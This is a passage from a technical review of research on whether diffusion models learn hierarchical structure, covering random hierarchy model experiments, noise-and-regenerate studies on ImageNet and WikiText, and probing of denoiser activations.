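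These findings affect when to run a synonym test. Favero and colleagues stopped training near the minimum of the validation loss, where a network may already be biased towards its training strings, especially at the first level it hasn't fully learned. Its relative sensitivity at that level may then depend on which strings it was trained on. It would be safer to train two networks on separate data and test both at several checkpoints, including the one where their outputs agree most. If both networks have a low score, it is more likely to come from the grammar than from the particular training strings.

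If a layer is tested too early, it may still be sensitive to high-level synonyms because training is unfinished, since the number of training steps needed to learn the rules at a level grows with the number of strings they require. Once copying begins, valid outputs no longer help to interpret the score, and it is not known whether a layer that is insensitive to synonyms stays that way.

The noise level also matters because, with Gaussian noise on one-hot codes, a network can denoise a nearly clean string by rounding, without working out any hidden symbols. If its layers respond to synonyms on such inputs, they may still represent hidden symbols at higher noise, where the output depends on them. A high score on clean strings therefore calls for a second test at intermediate noise.

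### Invalid strings from a network that has the rules

Using level-ℓ accuracy to test what a network knows assumes that invalid strings reflect gaps in its knowledge, but generation also depends on the sampler, which turns the denoiser's estimates into a sequence of steps. In *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data*, Shabalin, Elistratov and colleagues (2026) separated the network's errors from the sampler's on a small RHM. Its strings have eight tokens from a vocabulary of 16, and 16,384 of them are valid. They encoded each token as a point in two dimensions and trained a network on half of the valid strings.

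The standard sampler, DDPM, produced only valid strings with the exact denoiser, but 79% were valid with the trained network. The sampler therefore works if every estimate is right, but it handles the network's errors poorly.

The network begins to have trouble when t falls below about 40% of T. At high noise, the noisy versions of different strings overlap in one broad cloud. As the noise decreases, the cloud splits into clusters, until each valid string has its own. An error can then leave the sampler in the empty space between clusters. Training data consist of valid strings plus noise, so the network has rarely been trained on inputs from that space, and its next estimate is likely to be wrong too.

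Low-noise training makes recovery harder. Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that when a network's low-noise training inputs are all valid strings with slight noise, rounding is enough to denoise them, so training doesn't push the network to learn more at those noise levels. Given an input near an invalid string, an exact denoiser would move it towards a valid string, whereas rounding would produce the invalid one. A network may therefore apply the rules at intermediate noise but not in the last steps.

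Shabalin and colleagues tested whether such failures were avoidable. They ran the sampler to a chosen noise level, then finished the same string several times with different random noise. When they branched at 40% of T or earlier, nearly every large enough set of completions contained a valid string. When they branched at 5%, extra attempts didn't help. This result alone doesn't prove the network had learned the rules, because a network that combined valid halves at random would also eventually produce a valid string.

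Changing the sampler without changing the network gives clearer evidence. A standard step keeps part of the current noisy data, including any error in it. An alternative discards the current data and adds fresh noise to the network's estimate x̂ of the clean string:

x(t−1) = √α(t−1) · x̂ + √(1 − α(t−1)) · η

Switching to this step late in generation produced more valid strings from the same network, so at least some of the invalid strings must have come from how the sampler used the network's estimates. The switch also reduced the variety of the output, so a higher share of valid strings doesn't mean that the sampler reproduces the grammar's distribution more faithfully.

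The accuracies that Favero and colleagues measured are less susceptible to this problem because the data remain discrete symbols under uniform noise. For models with Gaussian noise, comparing single estimates with the exact solutions is a better test of whether a model has learned the rules than counting valid samples, because it doesn't involve a sampler.

### The same outputs from different computations

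A close match with an exact solution on new strings rules out simple memorization. The transformer experiment used 70,000 training strings, about one in every 92,000 valid strings. But a network can produce the same outputs as belief propagation by using a different procedure.

In 2024, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 16-token strings with a vocabulary of four, either to classify the root or to fill in one masked token. They trained some of the classifiers on data from cut trees and tested them on the full grammar. These classifiers matched the accuracy of the exact solution for the cut trees, even though a more accurate solution existed for the test data. The masked-token networks' outputs stayed close to those of belief propagation even on completely random strings, though with more scatter. Agreement on such unfamiliar inputs makes it likely that the networks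 and the exact solutions compute similar functions.

The two sweeps of standard belief propagation take eight steps in a four-level tree, but the transformers had only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore designed a transformer that gets the same answer in four layers by computing both sweeps at once and storing more numbers for each token. The design needs 28 numbers per token, and the trained networks had 128. The researchers present it as proof that the architecture can perform such a computation, not as an exact account of what the trained networks do.

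In the networks trained to fill in masked tokens, the early layers mostly combined neighbouring positions and later layers combined larger blocks. When the training data came from a cut tree, the blocks were no larger than those the cut had left intact. The researchers then froze a network trained on the full grammar and fitted small two-layer predictors to recover the hidden symbols above a token from the activations at that token's position. The first layer's activations were enough to predict the lowest hidden symbol, and each later layer made a higher one predictable.

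A two-layer predictor can do some of the computation itself, so its success doesn't prove that the network had already computed the symbol. Garnier-Brun and colleagues answer that they gave every layer the same kind of predictor and the same training data, so the differences between layers must come from the activations. They also got similar results with predictors trained on only some of the positions.

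These predictors measure something different from the synonym test. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so information about the original token can remain alongside the new hidden symbol. A predictor could therefore recover the symbol accurately from a layer that still responds strongly to synonyms. Neither measurement shows that later layers use the symbol. Testing that would take an intervention like the activation swap proposed for the U-Net.

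## Noising and regenerating real images and text

The synonym test needs a list of rules, which nobody has for photographs or English text. Researchers can instead make variants with a diffusion model. In a forward-backward experiment, they add noise to a real sample up to a chosen level t, then denoise it to get a related new sample. With a little noise, the new version of a leopard photograph has slightly different eyes. With more noise, larger parts change, and past a threshold the new image shows a wolf or a butterfly.

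The studies below compare samples before and after noising and regeneration, or compare generated samples with real ones, often using the layers of a second network. They test for hierarchy in the data and in a model's outputs, but they don't examine the denoiser's own activations.

### How regeneration differs from a redraw

In the earlier example, where noise turned 0112 into ??12, an exact denoiser returns one of the four strings that fit, with equal probability:

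| Regenerated string | Level-1 symbols | Root |
|---|---|---|
| 0112 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1012 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0212 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| 2012 | 2, 1 | 1 |

The second string, 1012, is a respelling that a level-1 synonym redraw could also have produced, but half of the regenerated strings have a different root. A redraw keeps the hidden symbols by design, but regeneration keeps them only if the noisy string still contains enough evidence to identify them. So the noise level controls how large a change is likely to be, but not which symbols change.

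The strings 0212 and 2012 also keep the original pair 12 under a new root. Similarly, in one image example from the phase-transition paper by Sclocchi and colleagues, a dog turns into a jaguar that has the dog's paws and ears.

### The class transition

With an exact denoiser, we can calculate how likely each hidden symbol is to survive. Sclocchi and colleagues did this for the 1,024-token grammar (v = 32, m = 8, s = 2, L = 10), treating the root as the class of the string. As the noise increased, the probability of recovering the root fell sharply to chance, while the probabilities for low-level symbols declined gradually. In theory, the drop becomes a step as the depth of the tree approaches infinity.

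To explain the drop, they simplified the noise. Each token's true value has probability p, and the other symbols share the rest equally. Averaging over random rules gives an approximate probability p′ for the correct symbol one level up:

p′ = ( p^s + c · (1 − p^s) ) / ( p^s + f · (1 − p^s) ), with c = f · (m − 1)/(mv − 1)

Here p^s is the probability that all s children are correct, and f is the share of possible tuples that the rules use. When f is small, most wrong combinations of children are invalid, so belief propagation can rule them out. The small term c covers wrong tuples that are synonyms of the right one.

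Applying the formula repeatedly shows how much a small difference in the tokens matters at the root. These are the results for the 1,024-token grammar with two starting values of p:

| Level | Starting at 0.35 | Starting at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tokens) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 (root) | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When p is above about 0.29, each level corrects some of the errors from the level below, but at lower values the errors accumulate until the root can be guessed only at the chance rate of 1/32. Such a threshold exists only if s·f is less than about 1. Otherwise, too few tuples are invalid for the errors to be corrected, and in a deep tree even slight noise hides the root.

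The right-hand column also shows why small features can outlast the class. The root is at chance, but each token's true value still has a probability of 0.25, eight times chance, so the denoiser builds a string with a new root from many of the old parts. Sclocchi and colleagues' theory predicts that low-level features can survive when the class does not. They therefore disagree with Jonathan Ho and colleagues, who introduced forward-backward experiments in 2020 and concluded that large amounts of noise preserve only large-scale features.

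### ImageNet images seen through a classifier

The theory assumes a perfect denoiser with access to the rules, so it might not describe a trained one. Sclocchi and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They regenerated 10,000 photographs, ten from each class, at a range of noise levels, using a diffusion model that generates 256 × 256 images without a class label as input.

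They compared each photograph with its regenerated version by running both through ConvNeXt Base, a separate network trained to classify ImageNet images. They rescaled every activation by its mean and spread over 50,000 other photographs, then measured the cosine similarity between the two lists of activations at each layer. This similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

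At low noise, the early layers changed most and the final class scores hardly changed. At about half of T, the similarity of the class scores dropped sharply. Beyond that point, the order of the layers reversed, and the early layers were the most similar. Three versions of ResNet, another kind of image classifier, showed the same pattern. A convolutional network trained to classify strings from a seven-level RHM also showed it when an exact sampler regenerated the strings.

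A control experiment trained a classifier with six hidden layers on data with two classes but no hierarchy, drawn from two well-separated Gaussian clouds in 1,024 dimensions. The similarity of the class scores again dropped at a characteristic noise level, but the similarity of the hidden layers' activations dropped with it, and the order of the layers by similarity never reversed. A drop in class similarity alone therefore doesn't indicate a hierarchy.

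The reversal is better evidence, but it may not require a deep hierarchy either. In pictures with a strong background colour and a faint pattern that determines the class, noise could erase the pattern and leave the colour. A classifier's early layers might then stay similar after its class scores had changed. The two-cloud control has no second feature like this colour. In photographs, broad areas of colour also tend to survive noise, and early layers respond to colour. The leopard's surviving ears look like reused parts, but the average similarity of an early layer can't distinguish reused parts from reused colours.

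### Changes that occur in blocks

If a hidden symbol changes, the tokens below it tend to change together. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure*, Sclocchi and colleagues looked for these joint changes. For each position i, they set σ_i to +1 if regeneration changed the token and −1 if it did not. They then calculated how strongly the changes at two positions were correlated:

C_ij = ⟨σ_i σ_j⟩ − ⟨σ_i⟩⟨σ_j⟩

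The angle brackets are averages over many regenerations of the same sample. After also averaging C_ij over starting samples, they combined all the pairs into one number, the susceptibility:

χ = (sum of C_ij over all pairs i, j, including i = j) / (sum of C_ii over all i)

The susceptibility χ is roughly the size of the blocks of tokens that change together. It equals 1 if tokens change independently, and n if they change in separate blocks of n whose tokens always change together. For the four regenerations of 0112 in the table above, χ is 11/7, or about 1.6, because the first two tokens usually but not always change together.

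The theory predicts that these blocks are largest at the class transition. Far below it, high-level symbols almost never change, and far above it, they almost always do. Near the transition, the same symbol changes in some regenerations and survives in others, and the many tokens below it tend to follow. The distance over which changes are correlated grows as

ξ ~ |ε − ε*|^(−ν), with ν = log s / log F′

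where ε is the noise in the simplified model, running from 0 to 1, and ε* is its value at the transition. F′ is the factor by which a small difference from the threshold value of p grows at each level. The closer the noise is to the transition, the more levels it takes for that difference to become large, and each additional level multiplies the number of tokens involved by s.

The test used 256 starting RHM strings of 512 tokens, with 256 exact regenerations of each. The correlations extended across the whole string at ε ≈ 0.74, close to the 0.73 that corresponds to p ≈ 0.29. With masking, a different kind of noise, the peak came when about 30% of the tokens were masked.

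### A control without a hierarchy

Correlated changes can occur without hidden symbols. For comparison, Sclocchi and colleagues analysed a Gaussian random field, whose values are not generated by symbols. Nearby values are similar, and the correlation declines as a power of distance. The field is a sum of waves of different lengths. Noise destroys the short waves first, so a forward-backward experiment restores the long waves and redraws the short ones.

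As the noise increases, longer waves are lost, and the changes become correlated over greater distances up to t = T, where the field is entirely new. Spatial correlations therefore do not generally produce a peak at an intermediate noise level like the RHM's.

But the random field also has no classes, so classes without a hierarchy could still explain the peak. In data with many classes and no levels between class and features, some regenerations near the class's noise threshold would change the class, and features everywhere would change with it. The susceptibility should then peak there too. The gradual growth of the blocks as the noise approaches the threshold is better evidence of a hierarchy than the peak alone. A random field with unrelated classes added would be a harder control, since it could produce both the peak and the gradual growth.

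### Phrases in WikiText and patches in ImageNet

For text, Sclocchi and colleagues used MDLM, a masked diffusion language model, to regenerate 300 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They regenerated each passage 50 times at each noise level. One passage describes US troops under attack by North Korean forces. With 10% of its tokens blanked, a few words changed, such as "mortar" to "artillery". With 50% blanked, the regenerated passage still described a battle, but whole phrases were different. With 90% blanked, it was about excavating a burial site.

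The changes were correlated over the longest distance, seven to eight tokens, when about 60% of the tokens were blank, and the susceptibility also peaked at that point. Sclocchi and colleagues conclude that text has a phase transition like the RHM's, but seven or eight tokens is about the length of a phrase, whereas correlations in the RHM extended across the entire string. They calculated the text susceptibility only from pairs of tokens up to ten apart, to avoid distortions from blanking a fixed share of each passage. The result is therefore stronger evidence that phrases change together than that a hierarchy reaches up to whole paragraphs.

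The random field is also a poor control for text. Text from an n-gram model, which chooses each word from the few words before it and has no variables for phrases, would be a closer one. If changes in that text peaked in the same way, hidden symbols would not be needed to explain the WikiText result. Sclocchi and colleagues report no such comparison.

For images, they regenerated 344 ImageNet photographs 128 times at each noise level and divided the results into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. They described each patch by its final-layer activations in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and measured how much these differed between the original and the regenerated image. The correlations spanned the whole grid at 60% to 70% of T, where the susceptibility also peaked. ConvNeXt's class scores dropped at about the same noise level.

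CLIP itself may have contributed to these correlations. The experiment used a transformer version of CLIP, in which a patch's final activations can depend on the rest of the image. If a new object appears in one corner, the activations for an unchanged patch elsewhere may change too. Encoding each patch separately would remove this effect, but it would also remove context that helps identify parts of objects.

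If the blocks are real, they are indirect evidence about the denoiser, because it can regenerate a matching block only if its estimates for distant patches or words agree. A denoiser that sees only small neighbourhoods should have the most difficulty near the class transition. But we can't tell from the outputs which internal variables produced that agreement, which was also true of the transformers that matched belief propagation.

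### Longer-range structure appears later in training

The U-Net trained on the RHM learned low-level rules first. Favero and colleagues tested whether models of real text and images learn in the same order. They trained MD4, a masked diffusion model with 165 million parameters, on about 10 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At several points in training, they generated about a million tokens and measured the correlations between tokens at different distances.

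Until the model had trained on about 70 million tokens, the correlations were no larger than sampling noise. As training continued, they appeared at longer and longer distances. After a billion tokens, the model combined words plausibly over short stretches but didn't produce coherent sentences. After 10 billion, the sentences were more coherent, although one sample still changed topic from a winter walk to a match against Juventus.

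A second measure used LLaMA-2-7B, a separate language model, to predict tokens in the generated text from the tokens before them. In real text, the predictions kept improving slowly as LLaMA received more context. In the generated text, they stopped improving at a certain context length, which suggests that words further back were no longer relevant. This length increased with training, consistent with the correlations.

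For images, Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net with 120 million parameters on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The model first generated textures, then broad areas of colour and vague structures, then parts of objects, and finally coherent scenes. At each checkpoint, they passed 10,000 generated images and a set of real photographs through ResNet-18, a separate classifier. They compared the activations using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets have the same distribution. The discrepancy levelled off first in the classifier's early layers, then in successively deeper ones.

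A classifier computes its deep activations from its early ones, so if generated and real images had exactly the same distribution of early activations, their deep activations would have the same distribution too. The early-layer measurement must therefore not have captured differences in how local features fit together, which showed up in the deeper layers. This supports the view that the model learned local features before it learned to combine them.

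Favero and colleagues call this strong evidence that diffusion models learn hierarchical structure step by step. Their theory predicts this order, but a model without hidden variables could follow it too, because correlations between distant words are weaker than those between neighbours, and any learner that relies on correlations needs more data to detect the weaker ones. On the RHM, the U-Net's activations provided additional evidence because they lost sensitivity to synonyms, but Favero and colleagues have no corresponding measurement for OpenWebText or ImageNet.

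### Noise level as level of abstraction

Since small amounts of noise change details and larger amounts can change the class, the noise level might serve as a scale of abstraction. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, apply this idea to image generation. Their method adds noise to an image, then repeatedly moves it in the direction of the score at a fixed noise level until it reaches a peak in the probability of the noisy data. The score is zero there, so the formula that links the score to the denoiser gives

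E[x(0)|x(t)] = x(t) / √α(t)

A rescaled peak is therefore the same as its denoised version. At low noise, the peaks lie close to individual images. As noise increases, they merge into peaks that many images share, which Wang and colleagues treat as concepts. They combined peaks from several noise levels to generate coloured digits and faces with combinations of features that were not in the training data. The results were better than those from the new example alone or from the nearest training class.

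*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, 2026) compares these merging peaks with Cobweb, a 1987 algorithm that sorts examples into a tree of concepts. Psychologists have found that people name things most readily at a "basic level", saying "dog" rather than "collie" or "mammal". The paper places a diffusion model's basic level at an intermediate noise level, where the class transition occurs. It reports that on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of small greyscale images, the merging peaks form trees consistent with Cobweb's and have similar basic levels.

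But peaks can merge without a learned hierarchy. For a finite set of images, the probability density of the noisy data is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one around each image. Adding noise widens the bumps until they merge, even if the images are random points. Distance in pixels largely determines which bumps merge first. In the 24-string grammar, 0112 differs in one position from 0212, which has a different root, but in two from its respelling 1012. Blurring these strings would tend to group them by surface overlap before grouping them by hidden structure.

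The RHM results also show that the features that survive don't always become more abstract as noise increases. Below the class transition, details change while the class stays the same, as the proposal suggests. Above it, small features can survive after the class is lost, so a very noisy image may retain more information about a leopard's spots than about which animal it shows. It is still reasonable to say that generation settles the class at an intermediate noise level, but this is a claim about the data and the sampling process, because an exact denoiser would have the same noisy distribution and the same peaks whatever variables it used internally.

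### Using regenerated images in an invariance test

Regenerated images could still be used to test a denoiser's activations directly, since an image generator can change parts of a real photograph. Researchers would regenerate a photograph many times at noise level t. They would then calculate relative sensitivity as in the synonym test, using the variants in place of respelled strings and adding the same small amount of noise to every input. A low score would mean little if t was small, because the variants would look much like the original and even a layer that merely copied its input would score low.

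The class transition offers a better comparison because, at that noise level, the same photograph keeps its class in some regenerations and loses it in others. A researcher could pair a regeneration that keeps the class with one that loses it, choosing two that are equally far from the original in pixels. A layer that represents the class should change more when the class changes, whereas a layer that follows the pixels should change by about the same amount either way. The paired images would also need to match in colour and texture, since these can differ between classes even at equal pixel distances.

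Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart did not run such a test on a denoiser with real images, and neither did Sclocchi and colleagues or Favero and colleagues in their later papers. The comparisons using ConvNeXt and ResNet come close, but those networks are classifiers, and training for classification favors discarding detail.

Making the variants with a diffusion model also introduces a circularity. If the denoiser under test makes its own variants and relies only on surface statistics, the variants would tend to preserve those statistics. Its activations might therefore change little even if an ear had become a meaningless patch of fur, and the low score would come from the choice of variants rather than from a variable for "ear".

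A separately trained generator would reduce this problem, but two models trained on the same photographs may have the same gaps. People could check whether the parts of each variant are still recognisable, although this would rely on human judgement, as Jo and Bengio's experiments did. Researchers could use the RHM to help measure the distortion by making one set of variants with belief propagation and another with a trained U-Net, then running the same invariance test on both. If the U-Net's own variants gave much lower scores, low scores on regenerated photographs would be poor evidence of abstraction.

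## Reading scene structure from the activations of image generators

Comparing photographs with their regenerated versions tests a model's outputs. To study the denoiser's layers on real images, researchers have mostly used linear probes. A linear probe estimates a property of the scene, such as how far away each part of it is, from the activations at one layer. The probe only computes a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so accurate estimates suggest that the network, not the probe, did the difficult computation.

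### Training a probe

For an image model, the procedure is usually as follows:

1. Add noise to an image up to level t, or stop partway through generating one.
2. Run the denoiser once and record the activations at one layer, which form a list of numbers at each position on a grid.
3. Find the weights that best turn each list into the label for that position.
4. Test those weights on other images.

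The probe applies the same weights at every position, so it can't compare one part of the picture with another. If judging depth requires such comparisons, the network has to make them.

A property may be easy to read at one layer and noise level but not at another, so researchers usually train a separate probe for each combination. The training labels come from people, depth sensors or, for generated images, another network.

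A probe's high accuracy means little without a baseline. In many photographs, things lower in the frame are closer, so a probe can predict depth fairly well from position alone. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) compared a trained image transformer, which wasn't a diffusion model, to a version with random weights. The depth probe's error was about 0.107 on the random network and 0.0875 on the trained one, a drop of roughly a fifth, so much of the probe's apparent success required no learned features. Another useful baseline is to apply the same probe to the network's input, which tests whether the property was already easy to read there.

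Results also depend on the type of probe. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) applied three probes of increasing power to the same activations. For MAE, a network trained to fill in missing patches of images, geometric accuracy rose from 0.60 with a linear probe to 0.70 with a decoder that could combine information from the whole image. The gain may come partly from information that the linear probe missed and partly from the decoder's own computation.

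### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues used probes to test whether an image generator relies on superficial correlations or has an internal model of the scene. They chose a version of Stable Diffusion whose training included no depth data. Its denoiser works on a compressed form of the image. A separate network, the autoencoder, produces this compressed form and later expands it into pixels.

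They generated images in 15 steps and probed the denoiser's 16 self-attention layers, which combine information from across the image. One probe separated the main object from the background, and another estimated relative depth. They trained the probes on 246 images and tested them on 371, using object outlines from TRACER and depth estimates from MiDaS as labels.

The score for outlines is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two shapes divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match. For depth, the score is an error, so lower is better.

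| Activations probed | Step | Outline score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

All the labels come from the finished image, so a probe at step 5 is predicting the layout of an image that is still being generated. A probe could outline the main object at step 2, when the decoded image still looked like noise. TRACER couldn't find the object in those noisy images, and MiDaS couldn't estimate depth from the decoded images until about step 11.

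That comparison favors the probes over TRACER and MiDaS, since Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each step. It also uses the noisy images rather than the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, which can be computed from its output at every step. Even a blurry estimate may show where the main object is, so the probe could be reading an early form of that estimate. The baselines in the table don't rule this out, but training the same probe on the estimated clean image would test it.

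The depth result is harder to explain as a blur. Even when the image is finished, depth is much easier to read from the denoiser's activations (probe error 0.47) than from the autoencoder's (0.84). The denoiser's convolutional layers, which cover only small neighbourhoods, generally gave worse results than self-attention. They began to improve only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, so that one filter covered much of the picture. This suggests that the depth signal depends on wide context, not only on neighbouring pixels.

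### More properties, and features found without labels

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2024), Zhan, Zheng and colleagues tested seven relations between parts of real photographs, for example whether a table supports a sheet of paper or whether a shadow belongs to a particular person. The photographs came with annotations, so unlike Chen and colleagues, they didn't need another network to supply the labels.

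They averaged the activations over each region in a pair, took the difference between the two averages, and trained a linear classifier on these differences to answer yes or no. They chose the layer and noise level on validation images, then measured performance on a test set. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50%.

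| Relation | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 96.3 | 94.5 | 81.3 |
| Perpendicular planes | 86.0 | 82.1 | 62.0 |
| Same material | 83.6 | 83.5 | 65.5 |
| Support | 92.1 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Object and its shadow | 95.4 | 95.8 | 89.0 |
| Same object, split by an occluder | 84.8 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| Which is farther away | 99.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 |

DINOv2 learns to describe images without generating them, while VQGAN generates them by a different method from diffusion. The depth question is probably easy, because even VQGAN scores 91.8, so the 99.6 is less informative than the result for perpendicular planes, where the networks differ by up to 24 points. Stable Diffusion scores lowest on material, which may be less closely tied to surface texture than it seems, since two pieces of fabric can look quite different. A low score from a linear probe can't show whether the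 network lacks the property or stores it in a more complicated form.

The third decoder layer from the output was best for all seven relations. The best noise level varied from 2% of T for material to 36% for planes.

Probes find only the properties that researchers choose to label. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Revelio*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units. If x is the layer's activations averaged over the picture, it computes

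z = TopK( W_enc · (x − b_pre) + b_enc ), x̂ = W_dec · z + b_pre

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Kim and colleagues used k = 32 and trained the weights W and offsets b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. They then looked at the images that activated each unit most strongly. On photographs of pets, units from one middle decoder layer of Stable Diffusion often responded to a single breed. Units from the narrowest layer responded more to the animals' position, and units from a later decoder layer responded more to textures such as grass.

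Each unit's class specificity was measured by the standard deviation of the class numbers among the ten images that activated it most. The best Stable Diffusion layer averaged 8.59 on the pet data set. Ten pictures chosen at random from the data set's 37 breeds would give about 10, so the average unit in that layer was only slightly breed-specific. The measure also depends on how the breeds happen to be numbered, since a unit that mixes breeds 3 and 4 looks more specific than one that mixes breeds 3 and 30.

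A separate classifier gives stronger evidence. It identified the breed in 88.6% of test images from the middle decoder layer and in 70.0% from the narrowest layer. It also reached 88.6% from a middle layer of a diffusion transformer, which has no narrow layer. But the classifier has four convolutional layers, so it can do much more of the processing needed to identify the breed than a linear probe can.

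### Why a moderate amount of noise helps

Classifying images from a denoiser's activations often works best after adding some noise to the images. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains this using simplified data. Each class varies strongly along its own set of directions and weakly, with standard deviation δ, along those of the other classes. The weak variation represents details irrelevant to the class, such as the background.

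If the class is clear, the ideal denoiser multiplies the two parts of the noisy input by different factors:

class part: 1/(1 + σ²)
other details: δ²/(δ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, the denoiser keeps 96% of the class part and 50% of the details. At σ = 1 it keeps 50% of the class part and about 4% of the details, so the class stands out more. With still more noise, the denoiser can no longer identify the class and spreads its estimate over all the classes. The class is therefore easiest to read at an intermediate noise level.

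On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs, the measured strength of the class signal rose and fell with a classifier's accuracy. Li and colleagues also found that the peak gradually disappeared as a model began to memorize its training images. Once the peak was gone, more noise only made the activations worse.

The results in *Revelio* fit this account. The class numbers were least spread out at 2.5% of T for pet breeds and at 20% of T for the broader categories of Caltech-101, such as elephants and sailing ships. Telling breeds apart presumably requires details that the larger amount of noise removes.

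In this simplified data, the denoiser discards some irrelevant detail, but only in the form of small variations. Respelling a hidden symbol in the RHM can change every token below it, which is as large a visible change as replacing the symbol. Suppressing small variations therefore doesn't explain how a network could ignore respelling.

### Readable and invariant

A probe tests whether a property can be read from a layer's activations. The synonym test uses a relative sensitivity score, and a low score shows that the layer has mostly dropped the differences between spellings. A layer can pass either test while failing the other.

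In the 24-string grammar, suppose a layer has one unit for each of the six valid spellings of the left pair, and exactly one of them is on. A linear probe can read the left level-1 symbol perfectly by adding the units for each symbol's two spellings, such as 01 and 10. But the layer's activations for 01 and 10 are no more alike than those for 01 and 12, which spell different symbols. A redraw changes the pair half the time, and two unrelated strings have different left pairs 5/6 of the time, so the relative sensitivity is (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5.

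| What the layer holds | Probe accuracy for the left level-1 symbol | S_1 |
|---|---|---|
| The spelling of the left pair | 100% | 3/5 |
| The root | 50% | 0 |
| The left level-1 symbol | 100% | 0 |

A layer that holds only the root passes the invariance test at level 1, but the probe's accuracy there cannot exceed 50% because each root allows two left symbols. Only the last layer keeps the symbol and discards its spelling.

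In the first layer, the probe learned the grouping itself from labels that put 01 and 10 in the same class. We can prevent this by training it only on 01, 12 and 20 and testing it on 10, 21 and 02. The first-layer probe would then have no basis for classifying the test spellings, since their units were never on during training. The last-layer probe would still be perfect.

A similar test for images would be to train a depth probe on one kind of scene and test it on another with different depth cues, such as line drawings without shading. Chen and colleagues tested their probe on new images of many kinds of objects, which rules out simple memorization of particular scenes. But the training and test images came from the same source and shared visual cues for depth. Their results show that depth can be read from the activations, but not how much the activations change when the appearance changes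 and depth stays the same.

### Diffusion transformers and text models

Many newer image generators use transformers instead of U-Nets, and these keep the same grid throughout. In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how readable such a transformer's activations are at different depths.

Their main test takes a point on an object in one photograph, such as an animal's ear, and finds the position in a second photograph with the most similar activations, so it needs no trained probe. Accuracy rises through the early and middle layers, then falls towards the output. Meng and colleagues argue that much of this fall occurs because late layers add information the network needs for its output, which obscures the signal for the object's parts, whereas the usual explanation is that late layers represent finer detail.

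Adding a trained linear layer to the test improved accuracy most in the late layers. Those layers therefore still carried the signal, although it no longer determined which activations were most similar. This resembles the grammar layer with a unit for each spelling, where a trained probe can read a symbol that the overall distances between activations don't reveal.

The prediction target also affects the pattern. A denoiser can predict the noise, the clean image or a mixture of the two. In networks that predict a mixture, the signal for object parts began to grow at a later layer. Two models that had learned equally abstract features could therefore score differently at the same layer because their training targets differed.

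For text, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained linear probes for sentiment on four diffusion language models. In MDLM, accuracy was 80.9% at layer 0 and reached 84.7% at layer 8. In the much larger Dream and LLaDA, it started at 86% to 89% and rose above 97%. Accuracy probably starts high because single words such as "terrible" reveal a lot about sentiment. The increase with depth is better evidence that a network has combined words, but in MDLM it is less than four points.

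*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) probed LLaDA and Dream for a different hidden variable, how far denoising has progressed. Linear probes predicted it well from the early and middle layers but did no better than guessing the average from the last layers. Nonlinear probes lost less accuracy there, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a layer lacks the information.

None of these text probes tests for a hierarchy of phrases, since a model could represent both sentiment and denoising time without representing clauses.

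### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe can recover information from a network's activations even if that information has no effect on the network's output. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from a model's activations. They also tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs like "These cats sleep" and "These cats sleeps".

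If the probes measured the grammar that the models use, models with more readable trees should make fewer errors, but Agarwal and colleagues found no significant relationship across the whole benchmark. The best-known kind of probe explained only about 5% of the variation between models, and another explained none.

They then checked whether the probe had found the one grammatical link that mattered, such as the link between subject and verb, in individual sentences from difficult parts of the benchmark. The probe's success matched the model's only 40% to 60% of the time. Two kinds of probe did predict accuracy on one type of grammar, but a control probe designed to ignore grammar could also predict performance on a grammatical task.

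This means we can't infer from a probe's accuracy that the network uses the information the probe decodes. The models may still use syntax, however. They may store it in a form that these probes miss, and a relationship that holds within each model may not show up in a comparison across 32 models.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the scene structure in its activations by changing the activations and observing the output. Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in images 512 pixels wide. They paused the denoiser at a layer, adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline, and let generation continue with the same prompt and starting noise.

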